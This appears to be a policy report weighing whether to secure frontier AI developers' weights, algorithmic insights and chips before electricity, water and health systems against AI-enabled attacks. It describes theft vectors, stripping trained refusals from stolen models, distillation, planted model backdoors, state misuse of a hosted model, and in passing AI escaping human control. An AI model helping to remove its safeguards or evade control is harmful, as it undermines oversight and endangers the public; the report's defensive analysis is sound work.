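# Securing frontier AI developers and compute before civilian infrastructure

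## What is being ranked: AI developers, chips and essential services

AI-enabled attacks are intrusions, thefts and acts of sabotage in which an AI model does some or all of the attacker's work, such as finding a software flaw or writing the code that exploits it. A government or philanthropic funder preparing for such attacks has limited money, few security specialists and an unknown amount of time, so it has to choose what to harden first. Hardening a system means making it harder to break into or disable, or quicker to restore. One view is that the funder should start with the companies that build the most capable AI models, their data centres and the chips inside them, and another is that it should start with electricity, water and health care.

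Governments had to decide what to protect first well before AI. *Critical Infrastructures*, an early report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, warned that a growing list of things to protect would force the federal government to prioritise. The first attempts went badly. The Department of Homeland Security's database of important assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, according to the service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and by then it listed petting zoos as well as nuclear power plants.

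### AI developers and their compute

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Its most discussed asset is its model weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that hold a model's abilities. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, focuses on weights because they combine so many expensive inputs: data, algorithms and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models). Anyone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, which estimates in the report put at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

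Model weights are stored in files, so anyone with full read access can copy them like any other files, leaving the originals in place. The owner may not notice, and nobody can recall a copy once it has left the owner's systems.

The size of a frontier model's weights makes them somewhat harder to steal. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download and run), has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, which is typical for compressed releases, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes and fit on a single consumer hard drive. Sending them would take about 31 hours at 100 megabits per second, but more than four months over a connection capped at one megabit per second. This is why some proposals would physically limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold weights.

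A thief who has a model's weights still needs some compute for inference (running the finished model), the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), and enough machine-learning skill to set it up. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, listed these needs in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo called them "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights from scratch, and said inference usually costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

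The hardware needed to run a model depends on the model and the number of users. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters, runs on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more AI chips for production use, according to the hosting company Northflank. A small group could rent or buy the single server. A 64-chip cluster is a major purchase, but still far less than training such a model takes.

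Anyone who has the weights can also get around the developer's safeguards. A developer that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse and block it, but it cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's machines. Refusals trained into the model offer little protection either, because further training can remove them.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make training work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into techniques for building and training a model, techniques for improving it after the main training run, and techniques for running it efficiently or well. It excludes model weights, raw datasets and whatever is already public. Insights matter because they let developers achieve more with the same compute. For language models, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about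 every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

Weights are large and can stay on a few guarded servers, while insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in conversation. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, but only that model. Someone who steals a training method gets no model, but can use the method in every later model they have the chips, data and engineers to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole that technique before its publication could have made all their later models more useful.

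A training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips on which a developer trains a model. Developers also need chips to serve finished models to customers, which exposes the weights differently. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights during serving, training tends to happen on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, whereas serving spreads the same unchanging weights across rented chips, shared data centres and many locations.

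The clusters depend on a chip supply chain made up of the firms that design AI chips, the plants that fabricate them, and the suppliers and shippers that serve both. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts this supply chain as part of a single AI sector, together with model development, data centres and the platforms that deliver models to users.

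"Securing" these assets can mean protecting what security engineers call confidentiality (keeping something secret), integrity (keeping it free of unauthorised changes) or availability (keeping it running). *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applies these terms to AI systems. Stealing weights breaches confidentiality, planting a hidden behaviour in a model breaches integrity, and cutting power to a training cluster breaches availability. Most of the writing on weights and insights concerns only confidentiality. Availability is a much more direct concern for clusters and chip plants.

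### Electricity, water and health care

In this report, essential services are electricity, water and health care, the civilian systems whose failure most directly endangers life. All three rely on ordinary office computers for billing, email and records. Electricity and water also depend on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves.

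The control system for a town's water tank is an example of operational technology. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a small industrial computer called a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target that an operator has set and switches on a pump when the level falls too low. The operator monitors the system on a screen, sometimes from miles away. An intruder who reaches the controller can change the target, stop the pump or send the operator a false reading. Electricity substations work the same way, with breakers in place of pumps. Hospitals have some equipment of this kind, for instance in their ventilation and backup power, but much of their exposure comes from the ordinary computers that hold patient records, test results and schedules.

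US law treats these services as critical infrastructure. Congress wrote the definition in 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks, and it is now in the U.S. Code section titled *Critical infrastructures protection*. It covers physical and virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their failure or loss would have a "debilitating impact" on the country's security, its economic security, or public health or safety. An asset qualifies because of what its loss would do, regardless of who owns it or what technology it uses. Congress named energy and water in its findings. Health care is covered on public health and safety grounds, and is now one of the 16 sectors that the government recognises under the definition.

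The same statute made it national policy that any disruption should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable" and minimally harmful. Most of those words are about limiting damage after something goes wrong. The Congressional Research Service accordingly distinguishes two approaches, which overlap in practice. Protection means identifying the most important assets and guarding them. Resilience means trying to keep the function going when some assets fail, through spare capacity, backup plans and training, so that no single asset matters so much. Resilience makes obvious sense for a water system, because engineers can restore a supply, but much less for the secrecy of model weights, which nobody can restore after a leak. "Hardening" therefore involves rather different work on the two sides of the comparison.

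The two sides also overlap, because data centres need electricity and often water. ARI treats outside infrastructure as part of the AI sector if it was built for AI computing, so a power plant on a data centre's campus counts as AI infrastructure but the public grid beside it does not.

### RAND's scale of attackers and security levels

Much of the vocabulary for discussing the security of AI developers comes from the 2024 RAND report. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 attack vectors, which are distinct methods that could help someone steal weights. The vectors fall into nine categories. Some are familiar, such as exploiting software flaws or tricking staff out of their passwords. Others include bribery, extortion, tampering with suppliers, reading secrets from a machine's electrical emissions, and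 armed break-in. One AI-specific vector is distillation, in which the attacker trains a new model on the target's outputs without accessing its weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights* also defines five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. With the experts' help, it scores how feasible each vector is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). These scores are the basis for five security levels. A defence against a vector first appears at the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on that vector, with some adjustments suggested by the experts. Eight vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried about criminals and its own staff could reasonably ignore them unless it was also worried about states.

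The table puts the levels in plain words, using the definitions that RAND published in 2024 and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced in 2026.

| Level | Whom it should stop | What one such operation involves, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1): hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2): capable hackers making a moderate effort | One broadly capable person with their own attack tools, several weeks, $10,000 |
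| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has far less money and skill but starts with access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications |
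| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

Unlike the other levels, SL3 puts employees in the same class as criminal gangs. Defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ. In the interview, Nevo used a simple calculation to show why insiders matter so much. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the company is 98 per cent sure that each one won't leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one leak is nearly two in three.

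A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, whereas a system at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The levels are cumulative, and the requirements rise steeply, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. Each feasibility score describes a single operation, but the most capable states can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so an attack that usually fails may still succeed eventually.

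The scale measures only protection against the theft of weights, so a company could score well on it and still be easy to knock offline. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added a parallel scale for insights, with 44 vectors, because insights are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people, which makes them harder to contain than weights. A company can aim for different levels on the two scales, for instance level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Neither scale applies to a water utility. The scales also don't specify which models or insights should have which level, so citing the scale does not by itself support putting AI developers ahead of anything else.

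### Three meanings of "first"

People who want something secured "first" may be talking about timing, money or official attention, and these can come apart.

First in time means starting earliest, usually because the work has a long lead time. Nevo and colleagues wrote that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take around five years to develop and deploy, and advised starting soon for that reason. Their advice would hold even if the work deserved a small share of the total budget. First in time can also mean doing one effort before the other. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after its first appearance, and concludes that export controls and similar tools give governments a limited window, which they should use to build defences further downstream. On this account, controls on AI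 come before the defences that provide lasting protection.

Ranking first in money can mean getting the largest share of the budget or being the best use of the next dollar. Suppose, for illustration, that power and water need $10 billion of work and developers need $1 billion. Essential services could rightly receive most of the money while the next million did more good at a developer, or the reverse. Private companies own frontier AI and much of the critical infrastructure in the United States, so a government can also rank something highly but pay for little of the work by requiring the owners to secure it.

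Priority in government attention covers official lists, lead agencies, intelligence sharing and senior officials' time. The United States keeps a classified list of priority infrastructure, which held 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier. Officials have judged candidates for the list by likely deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and harm to national security. AI is not among the 16 recognised critical infrastructure sectors, though ARI wants the president to add it. However, an issue brief from Auburn University (2025) argues that thirty years of broadening the term "critical infrastructure" have made it less useful for setting priorities. Attention also depends on the level of government. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security directed federal bodies to hand most of the work of managing infrastructure risk to the states, according to the Congressional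 Research Service.

A government could therefore start work on SL5 hardware this year, spend most of its security budget on water utilities and have its senior officials focus on the power grid, without contradicting itself.

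## The case for securing AI developers and compute first

People who would start with AI developers reason from what a single theft makes possible. An intruder who breaks into one water utility can harm that utility's customers. An intruder who copies a frontier model's weights can turn the model against any number of utilities, hospitals and companies, and can pass it on to others who will do the same. This claim, that one theft strengthens many later attackers on many targets, is the multiplier argument. Its parts recur in proposals from 2024 onwards, though no one author lays out all of them. Put together, they run like this:

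1. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, and running a copy costs little.
2. A thief can strip out the model's safeguards and use it where the developer cannot see.
3. One stolen model can help with attacks on every sector, many times over.
4. Nobody can recall a copy.
5. A handful of companies hold frontier models, whereas many thousands of utilities and hospitals need defending.
6. The strongest security takes years to build, so the work has to start well before the need is obvious.

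The conclusion is that defenders gain most by guarding the few places where these models sit, and should do that before anything else.

### How well the premises hold up

Training an AI model costs much more than running it on a small scale, but attacking many targets at once means running it on a large scale, which is expensive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a country's power to depend on how many AI chips it has as well as on how capable its models are. A state with its own data centres would be able to do far more hacking with a stolen model than a gang with one rented server.

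A developer that runs its own model can guard against abuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, scanning requests and answers for signs of an attack, checking customers' identities and closing accounts. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems with several layers of protection withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone bypassed them. Someone who steals the model avoids most of these protections, because they run on the developer's servers, and can remove the refusals with further training. *America's Endangered AI* (Heiding and Inglis, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced in 2025 that Chinese operators had used its models to target around 30 companies, agencies and institutions. The operators got a frontier model's help without stealing it, but Anthropic could discover the misuse because they were using its service. They would have left no such trace with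 a stolen copy.

The SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, suggests how a stolen model might let attackers carry out more intrusions. Attackers linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a software company's updates, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. The attackers then planted further malware in only 200 or so of them, directing each of those intrusions by hand. Some of that restraint was surely deliberate, since every extra intrusion raises the risk of discovery. But the attackers were probably also short of skilled labour, which a capable model supplies. A stolen model would probably help less with attacks that depend on the details of one particular plant, which a general model doesn't know in advance.

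On the problem of recalling stolen weights, Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about weights becoming public, because everyone, including terrorists, would then have the capability permanently. Nevo said in the 2024 interview that the fact that newer models soon overtake a stolen one matters for economic competition but not for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

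That reply applies better to biological weapons than to hacking. Defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that an older model would exploit, so a stolen copy becomes less useful to an attacker as the fixes spread. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems can go unpatched for years or even decades, because the operator cannot stop the equipment, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other components only work with the old version. A stolen model would therefore stay dangerous longest against the systems that the opposing view would protect first. Hendrycks and colleagues take this "patch lag" as a reason to keep capable models away from attackers, though a water regulator could just as reasonably take it as a reason to speed up patching.

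There are fewer AI developers than utilities, but attackers can still reach their models by many routes. Nevo notes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 policy proposal, that a leading developer's code can run to billions of lines and that the weights of a popular model sit in many data centres at once. If several companies have similar models, a thief needs to steal only the worst-guarded one. If five developers hold comparable models and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping its weights safe for a year, the chance that all five succeed is about 59 per cent. Hardening essential services, by contrast, is useful even when only some providers succeed. A hospital that can restore its records within a day helps its own patients, whatever happens at other hospitals.

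Nevo wrote that if American security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would "still be years away" from being able to do it. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, writes that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years, while leading models advance in months.

### Who makes the argument, and how far each goes

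Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential version of this case in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the leading developers treated security as an afterthought and were on course to leak their main breakthroughs to China. He thought algorithmic insights needed protection most urgently, because developers were then working out the methods behind the next generations of models. He expected model weights to matter most later, once a model could do AI research itself. His proposed remedies included data centres cut off from outside networks, strict vetting of staff and heavy government involvement. His account of lax security describes 2024, but later proposals have kept much of his reasoning.

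The most detailed plan is Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published in August 2025 by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It calls for a national effort lasting two to three years, coordinated by the White House. Government agencies would help developers audit their code and replace risky components. They would also fund tamper-resistant hardware, track AI components from manufacture to installation, and develop screening for staff with access to sensitive systems. Every quarter, the NSA (the National Security Agency, which breaks codes and protects government networks), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would try to break into important AI systems using previously unknown flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials.

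Data centres are the expensive part of the plan. Nevo would begin with a feasibility study, then build small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, and then full-scale SL5 sites. The government would own the full-scale sites and run them jointly with companies, much as it does its national laboratories, and they would cost tens of billions of dollars. The aim is "optionality", the proposal's term for having the tools ready so that the government could require them, or companies could adopt them, if a model turned out to be important enough. Nevo does not ask developers to move to SL5 straight away.

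Nevo also explains why companies would not do this unprompted. They bear only part of the harm from weak security. If a foreign state planted a hidden backdoor in a model for use in wartime, for example, the developer's peacetime profits would not suffer. A company that spends heavily on security will also fall behind competitors that don't.

At one point, Nevo does put securing AI systems ahead of securing what depends on them. More and more organisations, including those behind critical infrastructure, use AI to defend their networks. Nevo argues that they must first be confident that nobody has tampered with the AI, or relying on it will make them less safe. This argument concerns the integrity of models rather than theft, and it applies only to utilities that use frontier AI for their defence, so it gives a water company no reason to delay replacing its default passwords.

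Hendrycks and colleagues want much less security for model weights than Nevo does. They would protect weights against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, which corresponds roughly to SL3, but they call protection against superpowers implausible. They argue that it could take years of extreme effort and would drive away staff. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and many of their colleagues could not easily get a security clearance either. They mostly recommend ordinary measures, such as multi-factor authentication, limiting access to people who need it, better background checks, and warnings from intelligence agencies about attackers' methods.

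*Superintelligence Strategy* uses "compute security" to mean knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from terrorists and pariah states, through licences, inspections and chips that report their location. It opposes fortifying training clusters against rival states because its strategy relies on deterrence. Each superpower must know that the others can sabotage any AI project that threatens them, which is possible only while the clusters remain vulnerable. So although the paper supports securing weights and controlling chips, it is a poor source for anyone who wants to make AI data centres as safe as possible.

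Heiding and Inglis, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026, organise their advice around "chips, wires, and humans". Manufacturers and cloud companies would track restricted chips. Operators would monitor the data leaving their systems and rerun a small sample of a model's interactions on trusted, isolated machines to check whether anyone had interfered with the model. No employee could access the most important weights alone. They want binding minimum controls for private developers, largely for economic reasons. They cite Nortel, once Canada's largest technology company, which lost patents and know-how to Chinese hackers in 2004 and declared bankruptcy in 2009.

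They also want Congress to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, partly so that AI firms would get "priority access to federal resources". That phrase is the closest these proposals come to a ranking. But electricity, water and health care already have critical infrastructure status, so the change would only give AI the same status.

Arnold, a political scientist, would leave low-risk models almost unregulated and treat the riskiest ones, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Staff would need security clearances, and the government would audit the data centres. Arnold mentions critical infrastructure as a possible target for attackers after a theft, which makes it a reason to secure developers rather than a competing use of the money.

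These writers all advocate security for AI, but none compares an AI developer with a water utility or a hospital and concludes that the developer should be secured first. Anyone arguing for that priority has to construct the argument from their premises.

### Undisclosed flaws and cryptographic discoveries

Frontier models can now find software flaws and new mathematics, and developers keep the results in their own files. This is a further reason to guard developers, unrelated to running the models.

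A zero-day is a software flaw that nobody has yet reported publicly, so users have no fix for it. An AI developer whose model finds one will normally tell the software's maker and keep the flaw secret until a fix is ready. Until then, the developer holds a description of how to break into programs that people are still using. If its models find flaws faster than the makers can fix them, it will hold more and more of these descriptions.

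Someone who stole such a pile of flaw reports would not need the weights, AI chips or any knowledge of machine learning to use it. A good report identifies the program, the faulty code and the steps that trigger the fault, and may include a working attack. A skilled hacker can use it directly, and a gang can sell it. Defences that rely on the large size of the weights would not protect these reports, which are only a few pages of text. A cap on outgoing data might delay the theft of a terabyte of weights for months, but a report would get through in seconds.

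Attackers wanted stores of this kind before AI could fill them. RAND's catalogue of attack methods, which Nevo reprints, includes "direct access to zero-days at scale". Attackers can get this by breaking into the channels researchers use to report flaws, which gives them a steady supply of new ones. Some states have easier options. China, for example, requires researchers and companies with a presence there to report the flaws they find to the government, and Nevo has said that the government passes those flaws to its hacking units. A stolen store would therefore probably add less to China's abilities than to a criminal group's.

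Discoveries in cryptography work in a similar way. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. If a model finds a fast enough method for solving one, anyone who learns the method can write an ordinary program that uses it. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, with the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber director, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies added that the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat.

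It is hard to judge how much a thief would gain from these discoveries. The NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms, or say whether the private disclosures went beyond what was already public (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Two days earlier, Anthropic had published one such discovery, a theoretical attack found by its unreleased models on the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. A group of independent cryptographers judged that the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Matishak and Martin (2026, *Feds*) could not establish whether the agencies had Anthropic's work in mind when they issued the warning. Experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there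 was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

If every undisclosed result resembles Anthropic's, an attacker would gain very little by stealing them. A practical attack on encryption would be more damaging because it would also expose data copied in the past. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Changing a hospital's encryption tomorrow won't protect records copied last year. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that an adversary could obtain such a discovery by theft as well as through its own research.

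Most of the remedy lies outside the AI companies, though. The NSA advised replacing vulnerable encryption sooner. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order from June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, and 2035 for completing the change across government agencies. Similarly, a software flaw is no longer worth stealing once every user has installed the fix. Guarding the developer protects people in the meantime, and how long they need that protection depends on how quickly banks, hospitals and utilities update their systems. Others also hold the secrets. Anthropic showed its result to the government and to outside cryptographers before publishing it, and a software maker receives the report of every flaw in its products, so a thief could try any of them.

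### Stolen weights and a rival's own AI research

Some advocates worry more about a rival using a model that is good at AI research than about hacking. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a model does world-class AI research at 100 times a human's pace, and its owner runs 10,000 copies, nominally the equivalent of a million researchers. The copies would have to wait for experiments and share limited chips, but even a tenfold speed-up overall would fit ten years of progress into one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion". They think a country that got far enough ahead this way might gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning lasting dominance over its rivals. They also think that anyone who attempted it at full speed would probably lose control of the AI.

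A thief who copied such a model would start level with its developer without having paid for the training. A stolen hacking tool tends to become less useful as defenders fix the flaws it exploits, but a stolen model that can do AI research could design its own successor, so the benefit to the thief might grow. The speed of that growth would depend on how many chips the thief had, since a tenth of the chips would run roughly a tenth of the copies, which is one reason the same authors care about chip controls. The prospect of AI designing its own successor has also become less remote since they wrote. Faisal reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned about progress towards AI systems that improve themselves.

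The stakes include cyberattack but extend beyond it. The weapons that Hendrycks and colleagues say advanced AI might produce include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Arnold's central concern is that China will get artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most mental work) before the United States, perhaps with the help of espionage, and use it to dominate militarily and economically.

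How much weight the future balance of power should get depends on the funder's purpose. A defence ministry has good reason to give it a lot. A fund that exists to keep hospitals running through cyberattacks has much less reason to, and would distort its comparison if it added the whole future balance of power to one side. The larger stake also doesn't by itself justify SL5. Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility of a strategic monopoly very seriously, yet would rely on the threat of sabotage to prevent one and advise against trying to keep model weights from rival superpowers.

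### From importance to priority

Suppose the multiplier argument is right and the theft of a frontier model would be a disaster. It still doesn't follow that the next million dollars should go to protecting developers. That depends on whether theft is likely without the extra money, whether the money would prevent it, and whether attackers could get much the same ability in some other way. These factors multiply:

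*harm avoided = chance of theft × share of thefts prevented × share of the harm that depends on theft × total harm*

In an example with invented numbers, attackers with a stolen model would do $100 billion of harm. If theft is 50 per cent likely, better security would prevent 40 per cent of thefts, and 70 per cent of the harm would happen anyway with other models, the security avoids 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × $100 billion, or $6 billion, of expected harm. If the figures are instead 90 per cent, 90 per cent and 10 per cent, it avoids about $73 billion, roughly twelve times as much, even though the theft is equally serious. Even the higher figure would justify securing AI developers first only if the same money would avoid less harm at utilities and hospitals.

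Decent evidence suggests that theft is likely. According to Faisal, two people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that both companies were at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own risk report from August 2026 described state attackers with new chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its safeguards. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from a small Indian security firm had broken into OpenAI.

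Attackers' interest is well documented, although weak defences and a successful break-in don't prove that anyone will reach the weights. Heiding and Inglis cite a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. They also cite the 2024 indictment of a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, for taking more than 2,000 pages of AI trade secrets. That case involved know-how and chip designs, which are easier for insiders to take than weights.

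Advocates disagree about whether spending would prevent theft. Nevo thinks the United States can build defences against the most capable states if it starts early, while Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that it should try. If they are right, extra spending would mainly stop criminals, terrorists and insiders. That would still be useful under the multiplier argument, because these groups may be more willing than a major state to cause indiscriminate harm, but it would do little against the attackers best able to exploit a stolen model.

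On present evidence, the weakest of the added premises is that attackers can get a frontier model's abilities only by stealing it. The operators in Anthropic's 2025 case used its service. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale, which copies abilities without access to the weights. Attackers can also use open-weight models. Theft could still do harm, since a stolen model may be well ahead of the alternatives, but the multiplier then applies only to that lead and only while it lasts.

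A public or philanthropic funder also has to ask whether the companies would pay for the work themselves. Nevo's points about competition and harm to outsiders suggest they will spend too little. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and should be required to. If she is right, a legal requirement could raise their security at much less public expense than a subsidy. A requirement is less likely to produce full-scale SL5 data centres, which Nevo expects nobody to build without government support.

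The early stages of Nevo's plan are easier to justify than the later ones. A feasibility study and a few pilot sites would cost far less than full-scale construction, and spending more later could not make up for the time lost by delaying them. A government that is unsure about all three added premises could reasonably start this early work now. Committing tens of billions of dollars to the full-scale sites would require much better evidence that the defences would withstand attacks by states and that a stolen model would give attackers something they could not soon get elsewhere.

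## The case for hardening power, water and health systems first

The theft of a frontier model harms nobody until someone uses the copy against a target. People who would start with essential services therefore begin from the target, such as a hospital that loses its patient records or a town that loses its water. No single author gives the whole argument, but the pieces add up to six premises:

1. People fall ill or die when electricity, water or health care fails.
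2. Attackers can already reach these services without a stolen model.
3. Dangerous AI capabilities spread by many routes, so a defence that guards one route is brittle.
4. Hardening a service protects it against every attacker, whatever tools they use.
5. Repairs take a long time, so they must start before the capabilities spread.
6. Utilities and hospitals lack the money for this work, whereas AI companies can pay for their own security.

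Attackers can almost certainly reach these services. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure, including one on American water systems that used a script apparently written by AI. But getting into a utility's network is easier than making its equipment do something dangerous. David Mussington, who led infrastructure security at CISA from 2021 to 2024, discusses this in *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* (2026). (Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model announced in April 2026 that is unusually good at finding software flaws.) Mussington reports that frontier models at the time completed an average of 1.3 out of seven steps in realistic attacks on industrial control systems, because their training data contained little about the specialised protocols and controllers. He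 expected attackers to close this gap and wanted defenders to harden control systems before they did.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

The claim that capabilities spread by many routes matters most in deciding what to secure first. If theft were the only route, guarding the developers would protect every utility at once. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why theft isn't the only route.

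Toner was replying to a plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or create bioweapons, that some people would try, and that society is not ready. She disagrees that the answer is to prevent access indefinitely.

She reasons from a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whichever models are most capable at a given time. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. Training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, so only a few organisations can do it, and a government can keep track of them. But once a model has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly, so a government trying to keep that ability from terrorists has to control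 more and more people.

The cost falls because researchers find more efficient training methods and because chips improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in compute to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. That is close to the eight-month halving time for language models, at which three halvings in two years leave an eighth of the original compute. At that rate, a capability that cost $100 million to train would cost $12.5 million after two years and about $1.6 million after four, even if chips got no cheaper. Running models also gets cheaper. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

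She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a given AI capability would similarly become more intrusive and less effective over time.

Toner proposes treating the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In her account, the buffer starts with a clear forecast of the capability and ends when the capability is widely available. If testers see a new hacking ability coming three months before a frontier model has it, and open-weight models catch up eight months after that, defenders have 11 months to prepare. Forecasting the capability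 earlier or delaying its spread would give them more time.

She suggests using this time to warn infrastructure operators and help them rework their security, to build the abilities of the newest models into widely used defensive software, and to plan for recovery from major attacks. This is only a sketch, she says, because she is not a cybersecurity expert. Some people have told her that defenders with the newest models can always beat attackers with older ones. She thinks relying on that advantage will work to some extent in some cases, but would make it only one part of the preparation.

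Toner favours limited efforts to delay the spread of AI capabilities, and she values the current lag of months or years between new private frontier models and their open equivalents. Her argument excludes AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control. People have often adapted to dangerous new tools in the wrong hands, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

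Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short. Operators may take too long to change their practices, or a new technique may suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking. Mussington describes something close to the second possibility. In research published in April 2026, a team took a mid-tier open-weight model and added a harness, the software that directs a model and connects it to tools. The combination found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser, two of them critical. Toner says she wouldn't "particularly like our chances" if several such threats came at once, amid economic and political upheaval.

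### Resilience and the single chokepoint

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. The methods for building AI are widely known, and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat nonproliferation controls, and it would do the most damage in a society that had relied on them and neglected its other defences.

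Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is the history of the internet. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage. The response was to pay people for reporting flaws, test software automatically and patch it faster, while access to computers stayed open. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense. This is more encouraging for a browser, whose maker can send a fix to every user within days, than for a water utility that cannot stop its pumps to install one. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that hospitals and power grids are under-defended and face real risk. They say that investing in resilience would be far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, but they don't estimate the cost of either.

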